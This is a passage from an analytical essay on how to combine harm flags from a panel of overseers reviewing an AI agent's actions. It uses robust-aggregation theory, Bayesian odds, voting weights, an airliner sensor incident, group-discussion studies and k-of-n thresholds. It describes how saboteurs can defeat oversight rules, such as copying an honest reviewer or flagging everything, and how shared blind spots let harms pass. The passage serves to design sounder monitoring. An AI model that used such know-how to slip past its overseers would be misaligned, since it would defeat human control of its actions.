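Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, apply similar reasoning to one round of reports. They call a rule (*f*, κ)-robust if, for every group of *n* − *f* participants who might be the honest ones,

(output − group mean)² ≤ κ × (group variance)

A smaller κ gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose one overseer on a panel of nine may be lying, and eight report 0 while one reports 1. The eight might be the honest ones, and their reports have zero variance, so the guarantee requires an output of exactly 0, whatever the value of κ. Every rule with this guarantee therefore ignores a lone flag when the other overseers agree perfectly.

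The honest group might instead consist of the person who raised the flag and seven others. Their mean is 1/8 and their variance is 7/64, so an output of 0 meets the condition only if κ is at least 1/7. The general minimum is *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). For nine participants and one possible liar, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues prove κ values of about 0.98 for the trimmed mean, 5.2 for the median and 6.9 for a slightly modified Krum.

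The plain mean of those nine reports is 1/9, so an output of 0 is also slightly wrong if everyone is honest. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, cite a general form of this result by Yang and colleagues, that a rule that is robust in this sense is biased compared with the plain mean even without attackers.

### Losing accuracy when nobody lies

The bias can be large. Suppose an odd number of workers each hold −1 or +1, split almost evenly. The true mean is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1 or +1.

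Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, sorted the images by digit and split them among the workers so that different workers saw different digits. No worker was malicious. Averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the geometric median 82.60%. The coordinate-wise median, which takes a separate median for each number in the updates, reached 80.36%. When every worker had a similar mix of images, all four exceeded 97%.

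The test images were just as unbalanced, with the three most common digits making up nearly 90% of them. A model could therefore score 80 or 90% while failing completely on the rare digits. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. A harm panel's overall accuracy could mislead an auditor in the same way, because a panel that is right about 90% of actions may still miss every case of a rare harm.

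### Liars who copy an honest colleague

Attackers don't have to be outliers. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker. Their updates are identical to a genuine one, so no filter can single them out, but they give that worker's data more weight and the other honest workers' data less. The attackers choose their target by finding the direction in which the honest updates vary most and copying the worker furthest along it.

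With five attackers among 25 workers who held different digits, accuracy was 37.33% for Krum, 64.27% for the coordinate-wise median and 92.73% for the plain mean. When the workers held similar data, every rule stayed above 90%.

The attack would be simple on a panel that scores actions for harm. Suppose four honest overseers score an action 8, three honest overseers score it 1, and two bribed overseers copy the 1. The median falls from 8 to 1, while the mean falls only from 5 to 4.1. No score looks unusual, because at least three other overseers gave the same one. An operator who looked for liars among the overseers furthest from the median would investigate the four who saw the harm.

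### When too many participants are bad

Once half the participants may be bad, reports alone cannot guarantee an answer close to the honest one. If five overseers report 0 and five report 9, either half might be honest, and no output is close to both. More generally, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) state in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* that if *f* of *n* participants may be bad and *f* is at least *n*/2, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee to come within any fixed distance of the honest participants' best answer. A panel of nine can therefore withstand at most four liars, although methods that start from a few checked answers can learn despite a bad majority.

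The limit is lower when honest participants differ in a particular way. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a fixed limit such as ζ² fails even for ordinary least-squares regression, where honest gradients can move further apart as the model gets worse. They use a limit that can grow:

variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖²

*G* does the work of ζ, and *B* sets how quickly the differences grow. They proved that any guarantee requires *f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²), and that the extra loss is then at least

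(1/8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

The limit is the usual one half when *B* = 0 and one third when *B* = 1. In the second case, nine participants could withstand only two bad ones. A version of robust training achieves an error of the same order as this lower bound, so nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

More training doesn't remove this error. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) split the total error into a part that shrinks with training and a part that remains. They proved lower bounds for both parts and designed methods that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors.

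Ruan and colleagues studied local momentum, in which each worker averages its own recent updates. This removes the lasting error caused by random noise, but not that caused by differences in data. In their tests without attackers, momentum brought the robust rules close to the ideal result when 17 workers held similar images, but a gap remained when the images differed. Similarly, asking each overseer to score an action several times might average out her slips, but the other eight would still not know about the clinic.

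### Where the result applies

The lower bound δζ²/μ is zero if honest participants don't differ. According to Liu and colleagues, an algorithm can find the honest participants' best answer despite *f* liars if and only if any *n* − 2*f* honest participants would lead to the same answer as *n* − *f* of them. If those answers can differ by up to ε, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than ε, but one can guarantee an error of at most 2ε.

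When each of *n* sensors observes part of a system and *f* of them are faulty, one can work out the system's state only if any *n* − 2*f* working sensors would reveal all of it. With nine overseers and one possible liar, any seven would have to be enough. At least three of the nine would then need access to the clinic's systems, so that leaving out any two still leaves one who has it. The database panel has only one overseer with access. An operator can create this redundancy before the vote by giving more overseers access.

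Honest participants may also differ at first but agree on the final answer. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if the differences between honest gradients vanish as the model approaches the best answer, training can reach that answer despite a small enough share of Byzantine workers. They argue that large neural networks often meet this condition, because a single model can fit everyone's data. The clinic panel would come close to meeting it if the other eight overseers raised their scores after learning about the patient records, but they have no chance to learn about them in a single round of scoring.

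Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing for cases where the differences persist. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging *s* updates per bucket reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of *s*. But one bad update corrupts its bucket's average, so the share of bad inputs can rise by the same factor.

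The table shows their accuracy figures for workers with different digits. It includes centred clipping, a rule that starts from a guess at the average and moves any update too far from that guess closer to it, without discarding any. The mimic experiments used fewer training steps, so even the mean scored lower in them.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, buckets of two | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, buckets of two |
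|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

Bucketing would not have saved the patient records. If the operator divides the nine scores into three buckets of three, the bucket with the 9 always has the highest average, so the median of the three averages comes from another bucket. That median can't exceed 2.33, which is also the plain mean of all nine scores. Centred clipping does no better, because with a starting guess of 2 and a maximum distance of 3, it treats the 9 as a 5 and returns 1.89.

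In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues object that the random shuffle makes bucketing unreliable in the worst case. They propose nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself. They tested both methods against five attacks, with 17 workers, four of them attackers, and data that differed greatly between workers. The geometric median's worst accuracy was 57.86% alone, 39.83% with bucketing and 75.27% with nearest neighbour mixing. But on the clinic panel with one assumed liar, mixing turns the ninth overseer's 9 into 2.6 and every other score into 1.5 before the robust rule is applied. Moving each report closer to the honest average is useful for training a model, but here it removes most of the ninth overseer's warning.

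To be right in both worlds, an operator needs information that differs between them, such as who had access to the relevant systems, a check of the facts, a closer review of the flagged action, the overseers' past records, or their predictions of how their colleagues will answer. Without such information, the operator will be wrong in one of the worlds, but can choose which one by comparing how bad a missed harm would be with how bad a false alarm would be.

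## Working out when a lone overseer should be believed

To judge whether the clinic panel's ninth overseer is right or lying, it helps most to know what the other eight could have seen. A low score from one of the eight is good evidence that the deletion is safe if that overseer has checked the clinic's systems, but it adds almost nothing to the agent's notes if the overseer has read only those.

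### What a flag and a silence are worth

The arithmetic is easier with flags than with scores, so suppose each overseer either flags an action as harmful or stays silent. Suppose also that one action in a hundred is harmful, and that an overseer who can see the harm flags 80% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds. For nine overseers who judge independently,

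odds of harm after the reports = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₉

Each r is the probability of that overseer's report if the action is harmful, divided by its probability if the action is harmless. The starting odds of harm are 1 to 99. A flag from an overseer who can see the harm has a ratio of 0.80/0.02, or 40, which raises the odds to 40 to 99, a probability of 40/139, or 29%.

The formula should also include the eight colleagues' silences. If none of them could have seen the harm, each was equally likely to stay silent whether or not the harm was real, so their ratios are all 1 and the probability stays at 29%. For a colleague who could have seen it, the ratio is 0.20/0.98, so each such silence cuts the odds to about a fifth. If all eight could have seen it, the probability falls to about one in 800,000.

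In both panels, one overseer flagged harm and eight stayed silent. A *k*-of-*n* rule acts when at least *k* of *n* overseers flag harm, so it treats the two panels identically. Its error rates therefore depend on how many overseers were able to see the harm.

The overseer who raised the flag may also be compromised. Suppose the chance of this is 10% and a compromised overseer flags everything. The probability of a flag is then 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.82 for a harmful action and 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118 for a harmless one. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 40 to about 7, and the probability of harm falls from 29% to 6.6%. A small chance of compromise matters this much because honest overseers seldom raise false alarms, so most flags on harmless actions would come from compromised overseers.

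| Colleagues who could have seen the harm but stayed silent | Chance of harm if the flagger is honest | Chance of harm if the flagger has a 10% chance of being compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.29% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 4.7 million |

How much the possibility of bribery weakens a flag depends on what the flagger might have been bribed to do. An overseer paid to approve everything never raises a flag, so a 10% chance of that kind of bribery leaves the ratio at 40. If the only plausible bribe comes from a company that wants its product launched, the operator has no reason to discount a flag against the launch, but should give less weight to the fact that other overseers didn't raise one.

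### Why eight colleagues can miss the same harm

On the clinic panel, only the ninth overseer has access to the evidence. This is the easiest case to recognise, because the operator usually controls each overseer's access and can look it up.

Rare expertise has almost the same effect but is harder to spot. Nine overseers might all read the same chemical procedure, with only one knowing that two of the ingredients react. Suppose the other eight would flag 5% of such harms, hardly more than the 2% of harmless actions they mistakenly flag. Their eight silences then reduce the probability of harm only from 29% to 24%. Guo and Kong's argument for ignoring a lone flag applies to neither situation, because they assume symmetric experts.

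Capable overseers can also make the same mistake. The figure of one in 800,000 is right only if the eight silent overseers judged the action independently. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that all eight relied on a summary that left out the harm, in which case they would all be silent whether or not the action was harmful. The probability of eight silences is then about 0.10 for a harmful action and 0.87 for a harmless one. The ratio is about 0.12, which makes the probability of harm 4.5%. Even a 1% chance of such a shared error makes it 0.47%, almost 4,000 times the original figure. To defend a figure as low as one in 800,000, an operator would have to put the chance of a shared error well below one in 400,000, and it's hard to imagine what could justify that much confidence in any panel.

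Finally, colleagues may see the harm and not report it, because they fear delaying a launch or because someone has paid them. If each of the eight reports only one in ten of the actions they privately consider harmful, the probability that the action is harmful after one flag and eight silences is 17%. An anonymous form might bring out more of these opinions, but it would also hide who had access.

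Most of the numbers in these examples would be guesses in practice, but an operator can ask each overseer to record what they checked. An overseer who writes "read the agent's notes" should not be counted as having looked for patient records and found none.

### How likely harm must be before the operator acts

A probability of 29% means that the flag is more likely to be wrong than right, but that alone is no reason to let the agent proceed. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *M* the cost of a missed harm and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Letting the action go ahead has an expected cost of *pM*, and pausing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Pausing is cheaper when

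p > A / (A + M)

If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should pause the agent when the probability of harm is above 1/101, or about 1%. The operator should therefore pause at both 29% and 6.6%, even though about 93 of every 100 pauses at 6.6% would be unnecessary. If a missed harm is 10 times as bad, the cut-off is 9.1%, so the operator should pause for a flagger who is certainly honest but not for one with a 10% chance of being compromised. The decision changes when the chance of compromise reaches about 6%.

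At 100 to 1, the cut-off almost equals the 1% chance of harm before anyone has reported. The operator is therefore close to indifferent at that point, and should let the action proceed only if somebody who could have seen the harm has stayed silent. A flag from an overseer who is certainly honest justifies a pause if two capable colleagues stayed silent, but not if three did. If there is more than about a 2% chance that a shared error misled the colleagues, the flag justifies a pause even when all eight stayed silent.

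The formula compares costs for a single action, but a saboteur who discovers that every flag causes a pause can flag every action, and the operator bears the cost of a false alarm each time. That cost should also include what the delay does to other people. Pausing the deletion of an unused database does little harm, but pausing an agent that is restoring a hospital's network might cause harm, so one cost ratio will not suit every action a panel reviews.

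### Weighing one vote against eight

If overseers differ in accuracy, their votes should carry different weights. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied people who share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. They proved that the best rule is a weighted majority vote in which a voter who is right with probability *p* has the weight

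w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and a voter is right with probability *p* whichever is true, their vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by *p*/(1 − *p*). If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. A voter who is right half the time has a factor of 1, and so a weight of zero.

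Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example with five independent voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. Following one of the two best voters gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a simple majority vote does so only 87.7% of the time. The weighted vote reaches 92.7% by following the two best voters when they agree and letting the other three decide when they don't.

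Sometimes the best rule is to follow one person and ignore the rest. With three voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third outweighs the other two together, so their votes never affect the decision. If the first voter improves from 55% to 65%, that voter's weight rises to 0.62, any two voters outweigh the third, and a simple majority vote becomes optimal. (Shapley and Grofman label their weights as natural logarithms but print base-10 values, which are smaller by a constant factor and lead to the same decisions.)

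A lone voter on a panel of nine outweighs eight opponents, each right with probability *q*, only if

p / (1 − p) > (q / (1 − q))⁸

A lone overseer should rarely be believed over eight independent and moderately competent colleagues. If the eight are each right 55% of the time, the ninth must be right more than 83% of the time to outweigh them. This threshold rises to 96% if the eight are each right 60% of the time, and to 99.9% if they are right 70% of the time.

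However, overseers who all read the same notes are not independent. When voters influence each other or share information, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the group into blocs, so that votes are correlated within each bloc but independent between blocs. The operator gives each bloc a single weight based on how often it is right. If the eight overseers always vote alike because they rely on the agent's notes, they count as one voter. The ninth then outweighs them whenever she is more accurate than the notes.

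Dependence between votes can also make a split vote better evidence than a unanimous one. Shapley and Grofman imagine a group of three in which one unknown member is certain to be wrong and the others are each right 90% of the time. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. Nine voters in three such groups reach the right answer 88.6% of the time by simple majority. Taking a majority within each group and then a majority of the three results raises this to 90.5%. Real panels are unlikely to have a member who is always wrong, but the example shows that no general rule can turn a vote count into a degree of confidence without some idea of how the votes depend on each other.

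The formula also gives misleading weights if an operator uses overall accuracy as *p* when harms are rare. If one action in a hundred is harmful, an overseer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time and gets a weight of 4.6. The overseer who catches 80% of harms and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless actions is right 97.8% of the time and gets only 3.8. It is better to give flags and silences separate weights. A flag from the capable overseer then adds 3.7 to the log-odds of harm, and a silence subtracts 1.6. One flag therefore outweighs the silences of two equally capable colleagues but not three, which matches the earlier result for when a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

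### Two frozen sensors over Spain

An airliner incident shows how a voting rule can follow a majority that is wrong because of one shared cause. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 carrying 109 people took off from Bilbao for Munich in rain. Three vanes on the outside of the aircraft measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit. That limit falls as the aircraft flies faster.

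The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, gives the official account. Eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35 °C, sensors 1 and 2 froze. Their recorded values stayed at 4.2° and 4.6° while the aircraft kept climbing and accelerating. By 08:03 its speed had lowered the limit to 4.2°, and the computers, using the frozen sensors' values, had calculated an angle 0.3° above it. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the stall protection activated and lowered the nose.

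The co-pilot pulled the control stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower. The captain then had to keep the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

Sensor 3 was working, but it had no influence on the controls. As long as sensors 1 and 2 were both available, the computers calculated the angle only from those two. They used sensor 3 only in a check that compared each reading with the average of all three. A minute after the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the check rejected the unit that processed sensor 3's data. This removed the working sensor from consideration, though it did not start the dive.

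The check was bound to pick out sensor 3. If two readings are equal and the third differs from them by *d*, the average lies *d*/3 from the pair and 2*d*/3 from the third, so the third reaches any rejection threshold first, whether it is right or wrong. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the designers had programmed the computer to take two similar values as correct. That is sensible when sensors fail independently, since two broken vanes would rarely stop at nearly the same angle, but much less so when the same cold air can freeze two vanes within a minute of each other during a steady climb.

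The crew found no procedure for their situation. They reset two of the flight computers, without effect, and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians on the ground. At 08:31 they reported a fault message, "PH6 AOA3", which referred to the sensor that was working. The technicians suggested looking up the angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switching off unit 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36, saw no change and switched it back on.

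After reviewing the values, the technicians wrote at 08:52 that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen and reporting too high an angle. They suggested switching off units 1 and 2, then added that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. The crew switched off unit 2 at 08:59. With unit 3 already rejected, this put the controls into a mode without the high-angle protection. The captain no longer had to hold the stick back, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

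An automatic message had sent all three sensors' values to the technicians at 08:11, but they took another forty-one minutes to identify the likely cause. The fault message may have contributed to the delay because it listed the sensor that disagreed rather than the ones that had failed. A harm panel's software could mislead an auditor in the same way if it listed a lone dissenter under "reviewer errors".

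Once the technicians suspected the other two sensors, the crew could stop the computers from acting on them and fly the aircraft themselves, without first establishing that sensor 3 was right. Similarly, an operator who learns that eight overseers relied on the same incomplete notes can pause the agent without first proving that the ninth is correct.

The manufacturer examined the three sensors after the flight, with the BFU present, and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. In December 2014 Airbus told airlines that crews should switch off two of the three units if two or three sensors stuck at the same angle. European regulators made the procedure compulsory, and the US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring airlines to replace certain sensors. When the BFU published its report, it was still trying to work out how often such a failure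 might occur, and the summary *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* still describes the investigation as continuing.

### Facts that only one member knows

Overseers, unlike sensors, can tell each other what they know. If the ninth overseer mentioned the clinic in a meeting, her colleagues could change their minds before anyone voted. Psychologists have tested how well groups do this using a design called a hidden profile. The facts everyone has favour one option, but all the facts together favour another.

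In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each member read a different two, so the group together had all eight.

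The researchers also arranged which facts about the rivals each member read. In one version B looked best to everyone, because each member read all of B's good points and only one bad point. In another version B looked best to two members and C to the other two. The researchers told all the students beforehand that other members might have different information. The students handed back the descriptions before the discussion and had to rely on memory.

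Of the 18 groups with complete profiles, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion did not correct the initial bias. In the version that favoured B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. When the facts were divided, students remembered more of the winner's good points after discussion, but everyone had already read most of these. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, although often only one member had brought these to the group.

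Twenty-five groups began with three members in favour of one candidate and the fourth in favour of another. The lone member's choice never won. The majority's candidate won 24 times, and the other group chose a candidate no member had initially supported. Some of the lone members were wrong, because the count includes groups with complete profiles. But all seven groups that chose A from divided information started with at least two members who preferred A.

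Stasser and Titus point out that their task had no correct answer. "Best" meant the candidate with the strongest profile according to other students' ratings. The case for A was also scattered, so no member had a single decisive fact like the clinic's use of the database. A harm panel might have both a correct answer to find and a member who holds a decisive fact. Jarrett (2009), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups and more than 17,000 people. The groups spent most of their time discussing what all their members already knew, but performed better when the problem had a correct answer.

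Conflicting interests do not seem to be the main cause. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which group members were given the same preferences and paid according to the outcome, yet most groups still chose the inferior option. So people can fail to use a colleague's information even when nobody gains from hiding it.

What a group discusses affects how well it decides. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Every member received half of the facts, and the researchers divided the other half among the three. The groups talked more about the facts they all had, but the quality of their decisions depended solely on how much they discussed the facts that only one member had. A chair could direct the discussion towards such facts by asking each overseer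 in turn what they know that the others may not.

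## Choosing how many flags should stop an action

The ninth overseer on the clinic panel was outvoted because the rule required a majority to flag the action. The simplest remedy is to require fewer flags. With nine overseers, a majority vote is a *k*-of-*n* rule with *k* = 5. Lowering *k* to 2 or 1 lets a minority stop an action without anyone first having to decide whether the minority is right. It also causes more false alarms, and more still if someone on the panel is lying.

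### What each threshold catches

Suppose each of nine overseers flags 30% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, independently of the others. The 30% is well below the 80% assumed earlier for an overseer who can see the harm, and is meant for harms that most people overlook. If each overseer flags an action with probability *p*, the probability of at least *k* flags is

Σ C(9, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 9

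where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* overseers out of nine. Setting *p* to 0.30 gives the share of harmful actions that the rule stops, and setting it to 0.02 gives the share of harmless ones. For a single flag the sum reduces to 1 − (1 − p)⁹, which is 96.0% for harmful actions and 16.6% for harmless ones.

In the last two columns of the table, a saboteur who flags everything replaces one of the nine, so the other eight need to supply only *k* − 1 flags to stop an action.

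| Flags needed | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful stopped, one saboteur | Harmless stopped, one saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 16.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 1.3% | 94.2% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 0.06% | 74.5% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 0.002% | 44.8% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 9.9% | under 0.001% | 19.4% | 0.001% |

Although every overseer here is honest and equally skilled, a majority vote stops only one in ten harmful actions. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions a day and ten are harmful, the two-flag rule stops eight of the ten, along with 13 harmless actions. The one-flag rule stops nine or ten, along with about 165 harmless ones.

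The saboteur makes the one-flag rule useless, because the rule now stops every action. Under the two-flag rule, false alarms rise from 1.3% to 14.9%, since one accidental flag from any of the other eight overseers is now enough to stop a harmless action. An overseer bribed to approve everything does much less damage when *k* is low. One such overseer reduces the share of harms stopped from 96.0% to 94.2% under the one-flag rule, and from 9.9% to 5.8% under a majority vote.

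An operator also has to reconsider *k* when the size of the panel changes. If only five of the nine overseers respond, the two-flag rule stops 47% of harms instead of 80%. If the panel grows to 20, the same rule's false-alarm rate rises from 1.3% to 6.0%.

### Letting the costs pick the number

Engineers who study distributed detection have worked on nearly the same problem. In their version, many cheap sensors each send one bit, "signal" or "no signal", to a fusion centre that must decide whether the signal is real. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, show that if the sensors are independent and equally accurate, the best decision rule is a *k*-of-*n* rule, and they derive the best *k*. Write *d* for the probability of a flag when the action is harmful, *a* for the probability of a flag when it is harmless, and P₁ and P₀ for the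 shares of harmful and harmless actions. Then *k* is the smallest whole number that is at least

ln[ (P₀/P₁) × ((1 − a)/(1 − d))ⁿ ] / ln[ d(1 − a) / (a(1 − d)) ]

This version minimises the total number of errors, counting false alarms and missed harms equally. Multiplying P₀/P₁ by *A*/*M* gives them different weights, where *A* is the weight of a false alarm and *M* is the weight of a missed harm. The result agrees with the cut-off for the probability of harm based on the same weights, but is expressed as a number of flags.

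For the nine overseers in the table, with one action in a hundred harmful, the formula gives 2.50 when a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad, so the operator should require three flags. When a missed harm is ten times as bad, the formula gives 1.75, so the operator should require two. Two flags remain best until a missed harm is about 97 times as bad as a false alarm, and beyond that one flag is best. A majority vote, which requires five flags, makes sense only if a false alarm is at least 95 times as bad as a missed harm, and an operator is unlikely to believe that about deleting patient records.

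The choice between one flag and two often matters little. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss per action, measured in false alarms, is 0.205 for the one-flag rule, 0.209 for the two-flag rule, and 0.90 for the majority vote.

Kailkhura and colleagues also allow for attackers. In their model each sensor is compromised with probability α, and a compromised sensor may turn silences into flags, flags into silences, or both. The fusion centre can't identify the compromised sensors, but given α and how often attackers make each kind of change, it can recalculate *d* and *a* and use the same formula. Suppose each overseer has a 10% chance of being a saboteur who always flags. Then *a* rises from 2% to 11.8% and *d* from 30% to 37%. If letting a harmful action through is 100 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, the best threshold rises from one flag to three, which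 stops 71% of harmful actions and 8.0% of harmless ones.

An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can still try to make as many reports wrong as possible. According to Kailkhura and colleagues, the best way to do this depends on how common the signal is. When only one action in a hundred is harmful, these overseers' flags are wrong more often than right, so the attacker does best by leaving the flags alone and turning every silence into a flag, as the saboteur in the table does. If errors are weighted by seriousness, at 100 to 1, the most damaging attack is instead to reverse every judgement. Once half the overseers do that, the reports carry no information. Saboteurs who only add flags can't achieve this until every overseer is one of them, because the honest flags still reach the operator, who can raise *k* to allow for the false ones.

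### When overseers miss the same harms

All these figures assume that overseers miss harms independently. Two other panels have the same false-alarm rates but catch quite different shares of the harms.

On the first panel, 60% of harms leave no trace in the notes that everyone reads, so each overseer flags only 2% of them, by accident. Each overseer catches 72% of the remaining harms. Each therefore flags 30% of all harms, and an auditor who looked at one overseer at a time would see no difference from the original panel. On the second panel, only the ninth overseer can see the harm. She flags it 80% of the time, and her colleagues each flag 2% of all actions.

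| Flags needed | Harms stopped if misses are independent | Harms stopped if 60% are invisible to all | Harms stopped if only one overseer can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 40.8% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 39.3% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 37.0% | under 0.001% |

When overseers share a blind spot, lowering *k* from five to two gains less than four percentage points. Lowering it to one gains another nine, but almost entirely because overseers accidentally flag harms that none of them understood. Better notes would help such a panel more than a lower threshold.

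The last column describes the clinic panel. Here the two-flag rule catches only one harm in eight, and only when a colleague flags the same action for no good reason, though the rule looked like a sensible compromise in the first table. If the operator knows that only one overseer has access to the affected system, the threshold for actions on that system has to be one flag. The same panel can use two flags for everything else.

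Blind spots of the first kind are common among AI judges, at least. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation φ between the errors of nine models and found an average of 0.39. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that such a panel is worth,

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

then gives 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. No choice of *k* can rescue an item that every judge gets wrong.

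### Voting between sensors in shutdown systems

Designers of industrial plants have chosen thresholds like these for decades. A safety system meant to shut a process down when the pressure gets too high may fail to do so, or it may shut the process down when there is no danger, which engineers call a spurious trip. A one-out-of-two system shuts the process down if either of two sensors detects danger, while a two-out-of-three system does so only if at least two of its three sensors detect it.

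A *k*-of-*n* system acts when *k* of its *n* sensors report a danger. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that such a system still works when *n* − *k* sensors fail to report a danger, but withstands only *k* − 1 false reports. One-out-of-two therefore tolerates one silent sensor and no false reports, and two-out-of-three tolerates one of each. For a panel of overseers, this implies that *k* must be larger than the number of saboteurs and no larger than the number of overseers who will flag the real harm. No *k* meets both conditions if there is one saboteur and only one overseer who will flag the harm.

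*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the formulas behind these rates. Let λ be the rate at which one sensor develops a hidden fault and *T* the time between tests. If sensors fail independently, the chance that the system fails to shut down in an emergency is (λT)²/3 for one-out-of-two and (λT)² for two-out-of-three. If λ is also the rate at which one sensor gives a false alarm, needless shutdowns occur at a rate of 2λ for one-out-of-two and 6λ² times the average repair time for two-out-of-three.

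Suppose each kind of fault occurs once in 50 years per sensor, technicians test the sensors every year, and repairs take three days. One-out-of-two misses about one emergency in 7,500 and shuts the plant down needlessly once in 25 years. Two-out-of-three misses one in 2,500 but shuts the plant down needlessly about once in 50,000 years.

The figure of 50,000 years isn't credible, and Ye includes a correction for it. A share β of faults has a common cause that disables all the sensors together. This adds βλT/2 to the chance of missing an emergency and, for two-out-of-three, βλ to the rate of needless shutdowns. With β at 10%, the one-out-of-two system misses 0.11% of emergencies and shuts down needlessly every 25 years, while the two-out-of-three system misses 0.13% and shuts down needlessly roughly every 500 years. The shared faults almost erase the safety advantage of acting on one report,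 but requiring a second report still prevents most needless shutdowns. That is a good argument for two-out-of-three when all the sensors measure the same pressure, but it doesn't apply to the clinic panel, where the other eight "sensors" were not connected to the clinic.

Needless shutdowns also reduce safety. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it, temporarily or permanently, and that each restart is another opportunity for human error. If a one-flag rule pauses 165 harmless actions a day, the operator should expect someone to start approving the paused actions without reading them.

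In some systems, it also matters *which* sensors agree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a reactor with four sensors in two channels. The reactor shuts down when at least one sensor in each channel reports a problem or fails. Sensors A and C share a channel, so those two alone cannot trigger a shutdown, but either of them can together with B or D. A panel could copy this by requiring flags from two departments. This would prevent two colluding colleagues in the same department from stopping an action, but it would also prevent a lone witness from stopping one.

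### Thresholds in panels of AI judges

Recent experiments have tested different thresholds on real cases, with AI models as the judges. Models don't take bribes or hold keys to a clinic's systems, so the results are evidence about thresholds and shared errors, not about how people behave.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid, and human experts checked the feedback from six of them. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

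For each of the six models, Jain and colleagues compared the share of its feedback that the panel accepted with the share that the experts considered valid. The maximum error, which is the largest of these six gaps, was 14.8% under a majority vote and 2.8% under a veto by any four judges. It does not measure how often the panel misjudged a piece of feedback.

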